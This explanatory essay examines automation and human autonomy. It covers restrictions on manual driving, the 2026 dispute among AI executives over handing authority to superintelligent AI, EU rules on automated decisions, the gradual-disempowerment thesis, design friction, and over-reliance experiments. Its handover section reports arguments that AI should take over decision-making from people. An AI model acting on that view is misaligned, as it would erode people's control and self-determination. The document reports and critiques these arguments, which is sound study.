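**The law should restrict manual driving.** Risks that are small for each driver add up across a population. If a million people each drove 10,000 miles a year, they would be in about 37,700 injury crashes at the benchmark rate and 6,700 at Waymo's, a difference of 31,000. Congress rejected the seat-belt interlock even though it was expected to save lives, but a seat belt mostly protects the person wearing it. Manual driving also endangers other people, who have a stronger claim to protection than a driver who chooses the risk.

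Even so, the crash data leave much of the case for restricting manual driving unproved. Data from mapped city streets can't show that automated cars would be safer on a snowbound farm track. A ban should also be compared with milder measures, such as automatic braking or a speed limiter that drivers can override, which might prevent many of the same crashes. And if a city's residents could travel only in automated cars, one software fault or cyberattack could stop every car at once, a risk that today's crash averages don't reflect. Manual driving could serve as a fallback only if enough people still had manual cars and the skill to drive them.

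A legislature could charge for manual driving instead of banning it. Sunstein prefers economic incentives to mandates for pollution because they achieve the same reduction more cheaply. Ignoring fault, the two rates differ by 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. If each crash cost society $100,000, a figure chosen for illustration, the charge would be 31 cents a mile, or $3,100 a year for someone who drives 10,000 miles. People who valued driving enough could keep doing it, but in practice mainly those with money would have that option.

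### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how far this reasoning extends. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. On this view, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, to withhold control from an AI that had proved better than every human at curing diseases or averting disasters. Its proponents cited self-driving cars and said people should logically "drive far less, if at all" once statistics show that the machine drives better.

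Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives or safety are at stake. He had also said there would be many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

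Rival executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had said earlier that month that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch". At the DealBook Summit, Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to Castro's Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

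Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should not trade away "legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. He compared the question to the old argument over autocracy, in which faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government. He also said that the reporting had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, summarises him as opposing the first and having a more mixed view of the second. Amodei's examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thought greater autonomy for AI was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives. He accused unnamed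 rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply did not address his previous remarks.

Amodei's and Axios's central claims could both be true. Amodei denied holding the view himself, which doesn't show what his employees believe, and Axios relied on anonymous accounts of their beliefs. The Axios headline about "surrendering human free will" was much stronger than the article's first sentence, which referred to "some decision-making power".

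Driving shows why it is useful to distinguish governing from completing a task. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes and can agree on how to count them, so one driver can sensibly be called better than another. But people disagree about how much a city should spend on schools and roads, and they have no measure like crashes per million miles for comparing budgets. Claiming that AI "decides better" about a budget would already favour some people's priorities.

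But many decisions fall between the two. A system that ranks patients for a scarce treatment completes a task but also applies a rule about whose life comes first. Delegating many separate tasks can also add up to a loss of control. Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September and that each new version directly speeds up the development of the next. People at Anthropic still supervise that work, but it would be hard to name the one task whose delegation would end their control.

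### How common the view is

The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo described "handoverism" two weeks before the Axios report. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it much better than everyone dying. Others want this outcome, and Teslo cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were good for them. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this and asks where most of humanity would get to consent, or what democracy would mean afterwards.

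Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams calls the view mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has considerable influence in AI safety. He also reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, with a higher share inside the AI companies. Both estimates come from critics of the view, and Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing. The estimates also don't show what kind of support people have in mind, since the lab employee's resigned acceptance and Alexander's preference are quite different attitudes. Dean Ball made the same distinction when he attacked the industry's "silent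 consensus".

### Paying for autonomy

In *All Watched Over*, published in Windows on Theory in July 2026, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people but denies that this settles who should be in charge. He argues that people, institutions and legislators can decide how to trade off efficiency, safety and individual autonomy, and that they don't have to give up autonomy for the other two.

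Barak answers two objections. The first is that market forces will push people to cede control. He replies that an economy is ultimately about what humans value, and that this may change radically. The second is that safety requires a government, a careful lab or an aligned AI to be in charge. He agrees that the risks are real but replies that governments have often used real threats to take away freedom. For example, there were many Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, but Barak thinks the loss of liberty was still not worth it. He wants no single party, including the AI itself, to have a monopoly on intelligence.

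The reply about markets is the weaker of the two. The hundred households valued their fallback but lost it because none of them faced a decision that could save it. Barak's mention of institutions and legislators matters because they can make the trade for everyone at once. His argument also needs to address who is harmed when people keep their autonomy. A patient who insists on a human doctor and gets a worse diagnosis is harmed by her own choice. If a city keeps manual driving, some of the people injured so that drivers can keep their autonomy are pedestrians. A voter can reasonably accept the first trade and reject the second.

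If people make such choices openly, the result may no longer be a loss that nobody chose. Suppose a country debated for a year whether to let an AI system set its public spending, heard the case against it and voted in favour. Its citizens might still have made a mistake, and on Pettit's theory they might have acquired a master, but the argument about gradual loss would not apply to them because they made the choice deliberately.

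The dispute of November 2026 was much less than that. A few executives and writers argued about a future that most people had no chance to vote on. Williams says a handover is extremely unpopular with the public. If companies brought one about anyway, a small group would have chosen it for everyone else. If their employees did so believing there was no alternative, like the man Teslo quotes, it is doubtful that even they would have chosen it.

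Debating whether to hand society over to AI may also do little to prevent a gradual loss of autonomy. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they oppose such a handover, and their companies sell systems that take over more of people's work. All three could hold to that position while their customers delegated one task after another.

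## Governance responses: rights, limits and divided power

Legislators, legal scholars and AI researchers have proposed three kinds of remedy for a gradual loss of autonomy. Individual rights let a person challenge an automated decision or avoid the system altogether. Limits on method would stop governments and companies from replacing rules with technical controls unless the public has agreed. Dividing power is meant to keep companies and states dependent on people. These remedies address different premises of the argument, and all of them require somebody to spend money or time or to give up some safety.

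### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

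Someone who can invoke Article 22 can raise facts that the system's score leaves out, and gains some leverage over a company that doesn't need her business. The article therefore addresses the premises about incomplete measures and lost bargaining power. It does much less to preserve fallbacks, because a lender can comply with a few reviewers in one office and still close every branch.

The word "solely" could have left a large loophole. If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank employee signs the refusal, the agency can say that the bank decided, and the bank can say that a human did. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German bank had refused an applicant known as OQ a loan because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The German court hearing the dispute had found that banks almost always refused applicants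 with low scores. The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Otherwise, the bank couldn't have explained the score to OQ, and the agency, which could, would not have counted as having made a decision. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency as well as the lender must therefore comply with Article 22.

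The European Commission has proposed replacing the general ban in Article 22 with a looser rule. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The original Article 22 remained in force in December 2026.

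### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves, with stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The law firm Cooley lists the rules that kept their original dates, including the bans and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

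| Part of the AI Act | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, manipulation | Nobody may sell or use AI that distorts people's decisions through manipulation or deception in ways likely to cause significant harm | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50, transparency | Chatbots and similar systems must make clear that they are AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
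| Article 14, human oversight | Developers of high-risk systems must make it possible for a person to understand, overrule and stop them | Starts on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| Article 86, explanation | Whoever uses a high-risk system to decide about someone must explain its role and the main elements of the decision | Not postponed, but of uncertain effect before 2 December 2027 |

It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 takes effect for credit scoring, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the provisions that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A borrower could argue that the right has existed since August 2026, and a lender could reply that no system yet counts as high-risk. The question may matter little for loans, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, and consumer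 credit law already provides for an explanation.

The Act also exempts older systems from its high-risk rules. If a private lender starts using a credit model before 2 December 2027, the rules will not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. Lenders update their models, so the exemption may not last long in most cases, but it gives them a reason to delay redesigning a model that works badly for some applicants.

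According to the regulation, the delay was due to late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. Keeping the original date would have sharply raised companies' costs. The delay spares lenders that expense, but the people they assess have to wait sixteen months longer for the protection.

### One refused loan

Suppose the shop worker applies for her car loan in December 2026. A credit agency gives her 62 points out of 100, partly because she has had three addresses in two years, and the lender refuses anyone below 65. She moved because her employer transferred her between shops, which the score doesn't record.

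If she applied through a chatbot, Article 50 entitles her to know that she was dealing with one. The ban on manipulation probably doesn't help her, because a plain refusal doesn't distort her decisions. The ban would be more relevant if the lender had used its app to trick her into accepting a ruinous loan.

The lender relies heavily on the score, so under the SCHUFA ruling the agency has made an automated decision about her. The agency needs an exception to the ban, such as a national law that authorises credit scoring and protects her interests. If it has none, she can complain to the data-protection authority. Her complaint might eventually change how the agency works, but it won't get her a car this winter.

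Her quickest route is the new consumer credit law, if her country has put it into effect. She asks the lender for an explanation. In February 2025, in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that people can demand an intelligible account of how their data produced a credit assessment. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The useful answer for her is that she would have scored 68 with a single address. She sends the transfer letters and asks for a review.

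If the reviewer accepts the letters as evidence that she can repay, she gets the loan. The law then works as its supporters hope, because a human has considered a fact that the measure omitted. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, she can go to court, but that is slow. The German court in OQ's case sent its questions to the CJEU on 1 October 2021 and waited more than two years for answers, which did not settle the whole dispute.

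She may therefore receive a clear explanation and a fair review but still be refused the loan, because none of these laws gives her a right to credit. The procedure limits the lender's power to treat her arbitrarily, but it doesn't give her a way to get to work.

### When the reviewer only signs

All this depends on meaningful human review. That review could become a formality if the EU loosens Article 22, and Brownsword doubts that even the existing article works well. The article depends on automated systems making separate, visible "decisions" and on reviewers having the confidence to disagree with them. Reviewers have little reason to overrule a machine that everyone knows outperforms people.

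Some evidence supports the worry. The German court in OQ's case found that banks nearly always refused loans to people with low scores, although they were free not to. In Poland, job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

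A lender could test whether its reviewers catch errors by mixing some applications that it knows the model has misjudged into their ordinary work and counting how many they correct. This is a better test than how often they change the model's decisions overall, because even careful reviewers would change few decisions made by a very accurate model.

Careful review is also expensive. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year, 1,000 of them ask for a review, and staff time costs €40 an hour. If each review takes half an hour, the lender pays €20,000. If reviewers correct one refusal in ten, that is €200 for each of the 100 people who then get a loan. A lender whose reviewers spend three minutes on each file and change nothing pays only €2,000, and it can also say that a human looked at every contested case.

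The lender will probably pass the expense on to its borrowers, including those who never needed a review. That seems a reasonable price for correcting 100 mistakes, but regulators would have to check what reviewers do as well as whether they exist. Article 14 of the AI Act will eventually help, because it requires design that keeps overseers aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But the 2026 regulation weakened the training requirement, so companies that previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

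### A right to an offline life

A right to a human decision helps people whom a system has already assessed. The Swiss canton of Geneva has gone further, with a right that could protect the offline alternative itself. Article 21A of its constitution, as quoted by International IDEA (2025), protects everyone's "digital integrity", which includes protection against the misuse of personal data, security online, a right to be forgotten and "the right to an offline life". The Chaos Computer Club (2025), a German hackers' association, reports that 94 per cent of Geneva's voters approved it in June 2023, and that 91 per cent approved a right to digital integrity in Neuchâtel in November 2024. Digital Watch's *Digital human rights* describes the aim as protecting personal autonomy.

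This challenges the premise that fallbacks become more expensive or disappear. The households in the earlier example lost their counter because none of them could save it alone, but a constitution can require everyone to contribute.

But the wording doesn't specify which services must stay available offline, how far away the nearest counter may be or what it may charge. Constitutional rights also mainly bind public authorities, so the article may do little for someone whose bank closes its last branch. When a proposal for a similar right in the federal constitution failed in 2023, the parliamentarian Damien Cottier called it "more symbolic than useful", according to Swissinfo. The authorities in Zurich made the same point, and warned that they would have to build costly parallel structures to keep services available both online and offline.

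Each visit to the offline service would cost more as fewer people used it. If a counter costs 200,000 francs a year and handles 20,000 visits, each visit costs 10 francs. At 1,000 visits, each costs 200 francs, and most of the taxpayers funding the counter never use it. A council would then be tempted to shorten the opening hours, which would drive away more visitors. A right that sets no minimum standard might not prevent this. One with detailed standards might, but it could also oblige the canton to keep a counter that hardly anyone values.

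### Agreeing where technology may replace rules

Individual rights mostly apply once a system is running. Brownsword wants communities to decide beforehand where they will accept technological management, which makes an action impossible instead of forbidding it. This proposal responds to the claim that nobody chose the result, because an open debate would give the hundred households the decision they never faced.

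Brownsword ranks regulators' responsibilities in three tiers. The first is to protect the "commons", the conditions that any human community needs. These include food, shelter and safety, but also conditions in which people can choose their own aims and develop as moral agents. The second is to respect a particular community's fundamental values, such as its understanding of human dignity. The third is to balance interests day to day, for example by encouraging innovation while limiting its risks. A higher tier always outranks a lower one, so no gain in efficiency could justify destroying people's ability to choose their own aims.

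Brownsword borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Shannon Vallor to show why moral agency belongs at the top. Vallor imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens barely notice them and almost never do wrong. But the citizens can't explain why their actions are good or what a good life would be. In Brownsword's view, they rely too much on the laws to count as moral agents.

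Brownsword also suggests conditions for using technological management. There should be a transparent and inclusive public debate, and regulators should keep to any limits it sets. Someone must be clearly accountable when things go wrong. The community might insist on a human override or on being able to reverse the measure. A technical control should not trap people or restrict them more than the equivalent rule would. Private companies that use such controls should face public scrutiny.

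These conditions help distinguish cases that look alike. Xcel's thermostat lock does badly because the company suspended the override, and at least one resident said he hadn't known it could. Europe's speed limiter does better because legislators adopted it openly, kept the driver's override and restricted how the data may be used.

The ranking is hard to apply when people disagree about what belongs in the top tier, as Brownsword accepts they will. Suppose a city wants to remove its street signs because nearly everyone navigates by phone. If this damages people's capacity to direct their own lives, the city must not do it, however much it would save. If it is merely inconvenient, the council may weigh the inconvenience against the savings. Whether the council may consider the savings at all therefore depends on how the disagreement is settled.

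The cumulative effect of small steps is a more serious problem. At the lowest tier, a measure passes if a rational regulator could adopt it in good faith. Twenty measures could each pass that test over twenty years and together leave residents with few ways of doing things for themselves. A community could guard against this by periodically reviewing all the measures together. But when a household moves its bookings to an AI service, nobody has blocked anything, so there may be nothing to prompt a debate.

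Limiting the methods regulators may use can also lead to deaths. Congress did roughly what Brownsword recommends when it rejected the seat-belt interlock, a device that officials expected to save thousands of lives a year. An honest debate about such limits has to include these estimates, and the people who bear the risk should have a say.

### Measuring and protecting human influence

Rights and public debates depend on institutions having some reason to listen to people. In their thesis of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues predict that this reason will weaken, and they propose ways to preserve it. The proposals are meant to help people who object keep the bargaining power to insist on an alternative, which the argument assumes they will lose.

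"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring the problem first. Economists could track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and estimate how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI. Researchers could also measure how much widely read or watched material people still create, and how complicated legislation has become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand it. These measurements might give a society warning before the changes became too hard to reverse.

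The figures would need careful design. Suppose a credit model recommends 1,000 decisions, and an employee changes ten and signs them all. The human share of the decisions would be 100 per cent if measured by signatures and 1 per cent if measured by changes. The true share depends on how carefully the employee considered the other 990, which neither figure shows. Kulveit and colleagues ask how to tell useful assistance from a harmful loss of influence, and at what point the loss becomes critical.

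They also suggest direct limits, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. To strengthen people's influence, they propose faster, more representative democratic procedures and AI output that people can understand. Another idea is AI delegates that would represent a person's interests at the speed of other AI systems. A delegate might help someone keep up, but she would be handing over one more task and trusting the delegate in negotiations she couldn't follow.

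Kulveit and colleagues concede that limits on AI sacrifice some of the value it could produce, and that the incentive to evade the rules grows with the value lost. For example, if human sign-off costs a company €1 million a year and the company expects €2 million in fines for skipping it, the company will obey. If AI becomes so fast that waiting for a human costs €5 million, the company will save money by skipping sign-off and paying the fines. A country that enforces strict limits alone may also fall behind its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps that need international coordination. They add that nobody yet has a compelling picture of a society that uses highly capable AI throughout its institutions while people keep real influence.

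### Checking power with power

Dean Ball set out a related programme two months before attacking the AI industry's "silent consensus". The post, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), appeared on a blog run by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but gives Ball's own views, not OpenAI's. Ball shares the worry that AI may free rulers from depending on their citizens, and warns that people could then lose their power even while they kept voting. Ball says that no amount of growth or scientific progress would be worth such a loss of individual autonomy.

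Ball cites the warning of James Madison, a framer of the American constitution, that "parchment barriers" will not stop people who seek power. Written rights need rival institutions with the strength and motive to enforce them. In OQ's case, for example, the data-protection authority in the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and it took a German court and then the CJEU to establish that Article 22 covered the scores. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret the article, more than five years after the GDPR took effect.

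Ball wants power spread widely enough that no company or small group controls the economy, but not so widely that a malicious individual could harm millions of people. The post's principles include keeping human institutions in charge of world affairs and using law to strengthen individuals and small organisations. Another principle, "bounded legibility", requires an AI system's high-stakes actions to be traceable to a responsible human or human-controlled organisation when they affect bystanders' bodies or property. Ball also wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, and concedes that the principles are in tension.

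The principle most relevant to everyday life is that people should keep their autonomy in using AI even if this sometimes reduces security and economic growth. That answers the objection that a more efficient system must always win. But the post doesn't specify how much security or growth is worth giving up, or who should bear the loss. Refusing an AI investment adviser mostly risks a person's own money, but insisting on an unrestricted AI system may endanger her neighbours. Ball's principle that people are responsible for misuse helps after the harm is done, if someone can identify who misused the system.

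Kulveit and colleagues call for comprehensive regulation and major interventions across society. But Ball, like the libertarians who see the state as the main danger, would reserve collective action for a small category of serious risks. A law that made a hundred households pay 3 a year for their counter would also be collective action, and it is hard to see how losing the counter would count as one of those risks.

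## Design responses: friction, off switches and support for choice

Before a regulator or court gets involved, product designers have often already decided whether a system asks before it acts, what it shows and how hard it is to switch off. Most designers try to save the user time and effort. Some legal scholars and researchers think designers have taken this too far, and want certain products to be slightly harder to use.

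### Nothing to stop for

Friction is a delay, question or effort added to a system so that a person has to think or choose. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue that designers of digital products try to eliminate friction and connect everything seamlessly, and that this has hidden drawbacks. They think people develop their own beliefs and preferences partly by having to stop and think.

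An endlessly scrolling feed loads new posts before the reader reaches the bottom, so she never has to decide whether to carry on. Similarly, she clicks "I agree" on online contracts out of habit, because reading terms she can't change would waste her time. An AI agent that books her flight could accept the airline's terms without her clicking at all.

Companies use friction when it suits them. Frischmann and Benesch describe iPhone settings that let users turn on location tracking with one tap but showed them a warning and a second step in red text when they tried to turn it off.

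Supporters of friction accept that it can shut people out, and they don't value it for its own sake. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, can keep out people with visual or cognitive disabilities, who would gain autonomy from a smoother site. Removing effort is therefore a problem only where the effort was useful, and that has to be shown case by case.

### The freedom to be off

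Libertarians rely on Robert Nozick's defence of free exchange. He also imagined an "experience machine" that would give anyone who plugged in a perfectly happy simulated life. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger describe a version with nothing to plug into, in which smart systems cover the whole Earth and give everyone the most happiness at the lowest cost. They point out that the cheapest method might be to lower people's expectations until very little satisfied them.

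The philosopher Peter Singer told Frischmann and Selinger that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more than democracy. Someone who agrees with Singer has little reason to care about an off switch. Frischmann and Selinger reply that people disagree about what makes a good life, so a shared world should leave room for several ways of living, including ways that don't involve smart systems. They call this the "freedom to be off", a phrase that goes back at least to Frischmann's *Thoughts on techno-social engineering of humans and the freedom to be off* (2016).

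An off switch alone is not enough to give people a choice. Frischmann (2018), in *There's Nothing Wrong with Being a Luddite*, discusses the campaign to delete Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Many users could not leave because they relied on the site to keep up with relatives, organise events and deal with colleagues. They needed other ways to do those things, and friends and employers who would accept the change. Frischmann is also sceptical of apps that warn people about using their phones too much, since people who rely on such an app remain "always on".

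### Megaphones and speed bumps

Frischmann and Benesch want the state to require some friction. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech makes this difficult, because courts often strike down rules about how people communicate. They compare friction requirements to "time, place, and manner" rules. A city may ban megaphones late at night or require a permit for a march, as long as the rule applies regardless of what the speaker wants to say. Courts judge such rules by a less demanding test than they use for rules aimed at a message.

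Online, "time" could mean a delay before an action takes effect, and "manner" could cover the tools people use to reach an audience. Frischmann and Benesch's examples include a limit that WhatsApp introduced voluntarily after false rumours of child kidnapping led to lynchings in India. Once a message had been forwarded many times, users could forward it to only one person or group at a time. The limit applied regardless of the message's content, and WhatsApp reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70 per cent.

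They compare measures like this by asking what kind of friction each one creates, how it affects people, how the design produces it, what it is for, when it applies and who decides. A speed bump shows why all six questions are useful. It jolts drivers who speed without preventing them from speeding, and studies have found that it reduces injuries to pedestrians. But it also slows ambulances and is hardest on cyclists and people with worn-out cars, so it matters who decides where it goes.

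The analogy fits an AI assistant only in part. Megaphone rules and speed bumps protect other people, such as those trying to sleep or cross the road, whereas a compulsory pause before a traveller pays for her own ticket mostly protects the traveller. The rule's wording would also matter, because under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a law that singles out a subject is not neutral. A rule about "travel advice" would therefore be more vulnerable to legal challenge than one about all large payments, which might not count as regulating speech at all.

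### Redesigning a travel assistant

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to get her to a wedding in Vienna. The assistant ranks trips only by price and travel time, buys the best one with her stored card and sends her the tickets. This takes 20 seconds of her time. She later finds out that her sister is going by night train, and she would gladly have paid more to travel with her.

The redesigned assistant first asks the user what would make this a good trip. She types "there by Friday evening, with my sister if possible", and it doesn't interrupt her again until it is about to spend money. This follows a suggestion in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) to add small obstacles, such as an extra click, at critical decision points.

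The assistant shows her three trips with a reason for and against each, including the night train, although it scores worst on price and time. Each price links to the operator's page. The assistant also marks anything it could not confirm, such as whether the train still has a free berth in her sister's compartment.

The links are there because people tend to accept plausible mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people did tasks, including planning a trip, with a language model that researchers had seeded with false information. The people who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and accepted false claims even after hesitating over them. A long explanation of the assistant's reasoning might not have helped. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with a total of 731 participants found that explanations reduced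 over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Checking an answer through a link to the right line of a timetable takes less effort than working it out.

She can override the system's choice of hotel without starting the search again. A "take over" button gives her the options as ordinary links so she can book them herself. Cancelling takes no more steps than booking.

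To practise doing without the assistant, she plans two of her ten trips a year herself, and it comments only when she has finished. Her tickets are also stored outside the assistant so that she can switch it off in the middle of a journey.

The times below are invented, but they show where most of the cost lies.

| Change | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Saying what matters before the search | 30 seconds more per trip |
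| Comparing three options | 60 seconds more per trip |
| Checking and confirming before payment | 20 seconds more per trip |
| Planning a trip herself | 25 minutes in all, twice a year |

With the original assistant, she spends just over three minutes a year on booking. With the new one, she spends about 67 minutes: 17 on eight assisted trips and 50 on the two she plans herself. If the assistant helped with all ten, the total would be about 22 minutes. The questions and checks therefore add little time, and most of the increase comes from keeping up her planning skill.

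### Which abilities to protect

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) provides a theory for such changes. It concerns autonomy within one area of skill for people advised by an AI system, such as doctors making a diagnosis. This autonomy consists of competence, here the ability to make informed judgements in that area, and authenticity, or having values of one's own.

They argue that AI systems threaten competence immediately because the systems rarely signal when they are failing. A radiologist running an MRI scan can see when a patient stops holding their breath, and pauses the scan because the image would be unreliable. A user of an AI system usually has no such sign and has to decide when to trust it from general claims about its accuracy, so she trusts it too much or too little. The system's confidence score may not help, since slightly altered inputs can make a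 model give wildly wrong answers with high confidence. Over time, relying on the system may also erode her skill, and working with it may change what she values without her noticing.

Buijsman and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Give users enough information about the risk of failure to know when to doubt the system.
- Divide the roles between person and machine deliberately.
- Design training so that it protects skills.
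- Add the right kind of friction to choices, so that people can reflect on their values.

They don't want to protect every skill. They think it may be harmless for a programmer to become worse at writing code alone if she produces better code with an assistant, but they worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions or control their own values. By that standard, the traveller could leave comparing fares to the assistant and practise deciding where to go, with whom and why. That practice would take much less than 25 minutes.

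The framework is an argument supported by studies of particular professions, so it doesn't show how much autonomy any of these measures would preserve. Experiments have tested some of the measures.

### Making people think first

"Cognitive forcing" means making users think before they can accept an AI system's answer. In the version that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes, people must make their own prediction before they see the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early and influential experiment, found that forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. It also found that people tended to trust and like a system less when they did better with it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from forcing.

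*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) is the closest recent test of having users answer before the AI does. In the study, 24 people wrote texts of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with six chatbots deliberately made harder to use, and with no AI. One of the six, "User Echo", made people draft a response before the chatbot replied. Another accepted only prompts of at least 20 words, and a third answered only with questions.

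All six awkward versions made the work slower and more demanding. A text took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and more than twice as long with the version that required a minimum prompt length. All six also took longer on average than writing without AI. But people felt more strongly that the writing was their own. Their average rating on a five-point scale rose from 2.0 with the ordinary chatbot to about 3.0 with User Echo and 4.25 with the chatbot that only asked questions.

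User Echo was the least annoying, raising frustration less than a third as much as the minimum prompt length did. But it didn't clearly improve people's memory of what they had written, while the question-only chatbot roughly doubled it. Some people found ways around the obstacles. One padded prompts with repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. The experiment did not measure over-reliance, since nobody had to spot a wrong answer.

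In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI system's plan and a draft based on it, and put an error into three of the plans. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan. A second had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

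People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted them most often. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than having no friction. The results therefore don't fully support the paper's conclusion that this exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance". None of the exercises significantly increased the overall mental effort people reported. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, even though people who answered it accepted the most faulty plans.

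Other results suggest that friction needs good timing. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who rated their trust in an AI system above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before deciding. They relied on it more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. But *AI Watchdog* reports that three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

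Listing sources is a gentler measure. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. When the model listed its sources, people relied less on its wrong answers and were more confident in their own answers.

These findings give some support to the links and the pause in the redesigned assistant. They are less informative about its opening question, because the traveller's choice about the night train can't be marked correct or incorrect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that research on over-reliance has mostly used multiple-choice problems with right and wrong answers.

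### Testing the models themselves

An assistant's behaviour also depends on the AI model behind it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 models help people to shape their own futures. They prompted a language model to write 500 user messages for each of six behaviours. A second model marked the replies, deducting points from full marks for specified faults.

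| Behaviour | What the user does in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Has an odd priority that conflicts with, say, making money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
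| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

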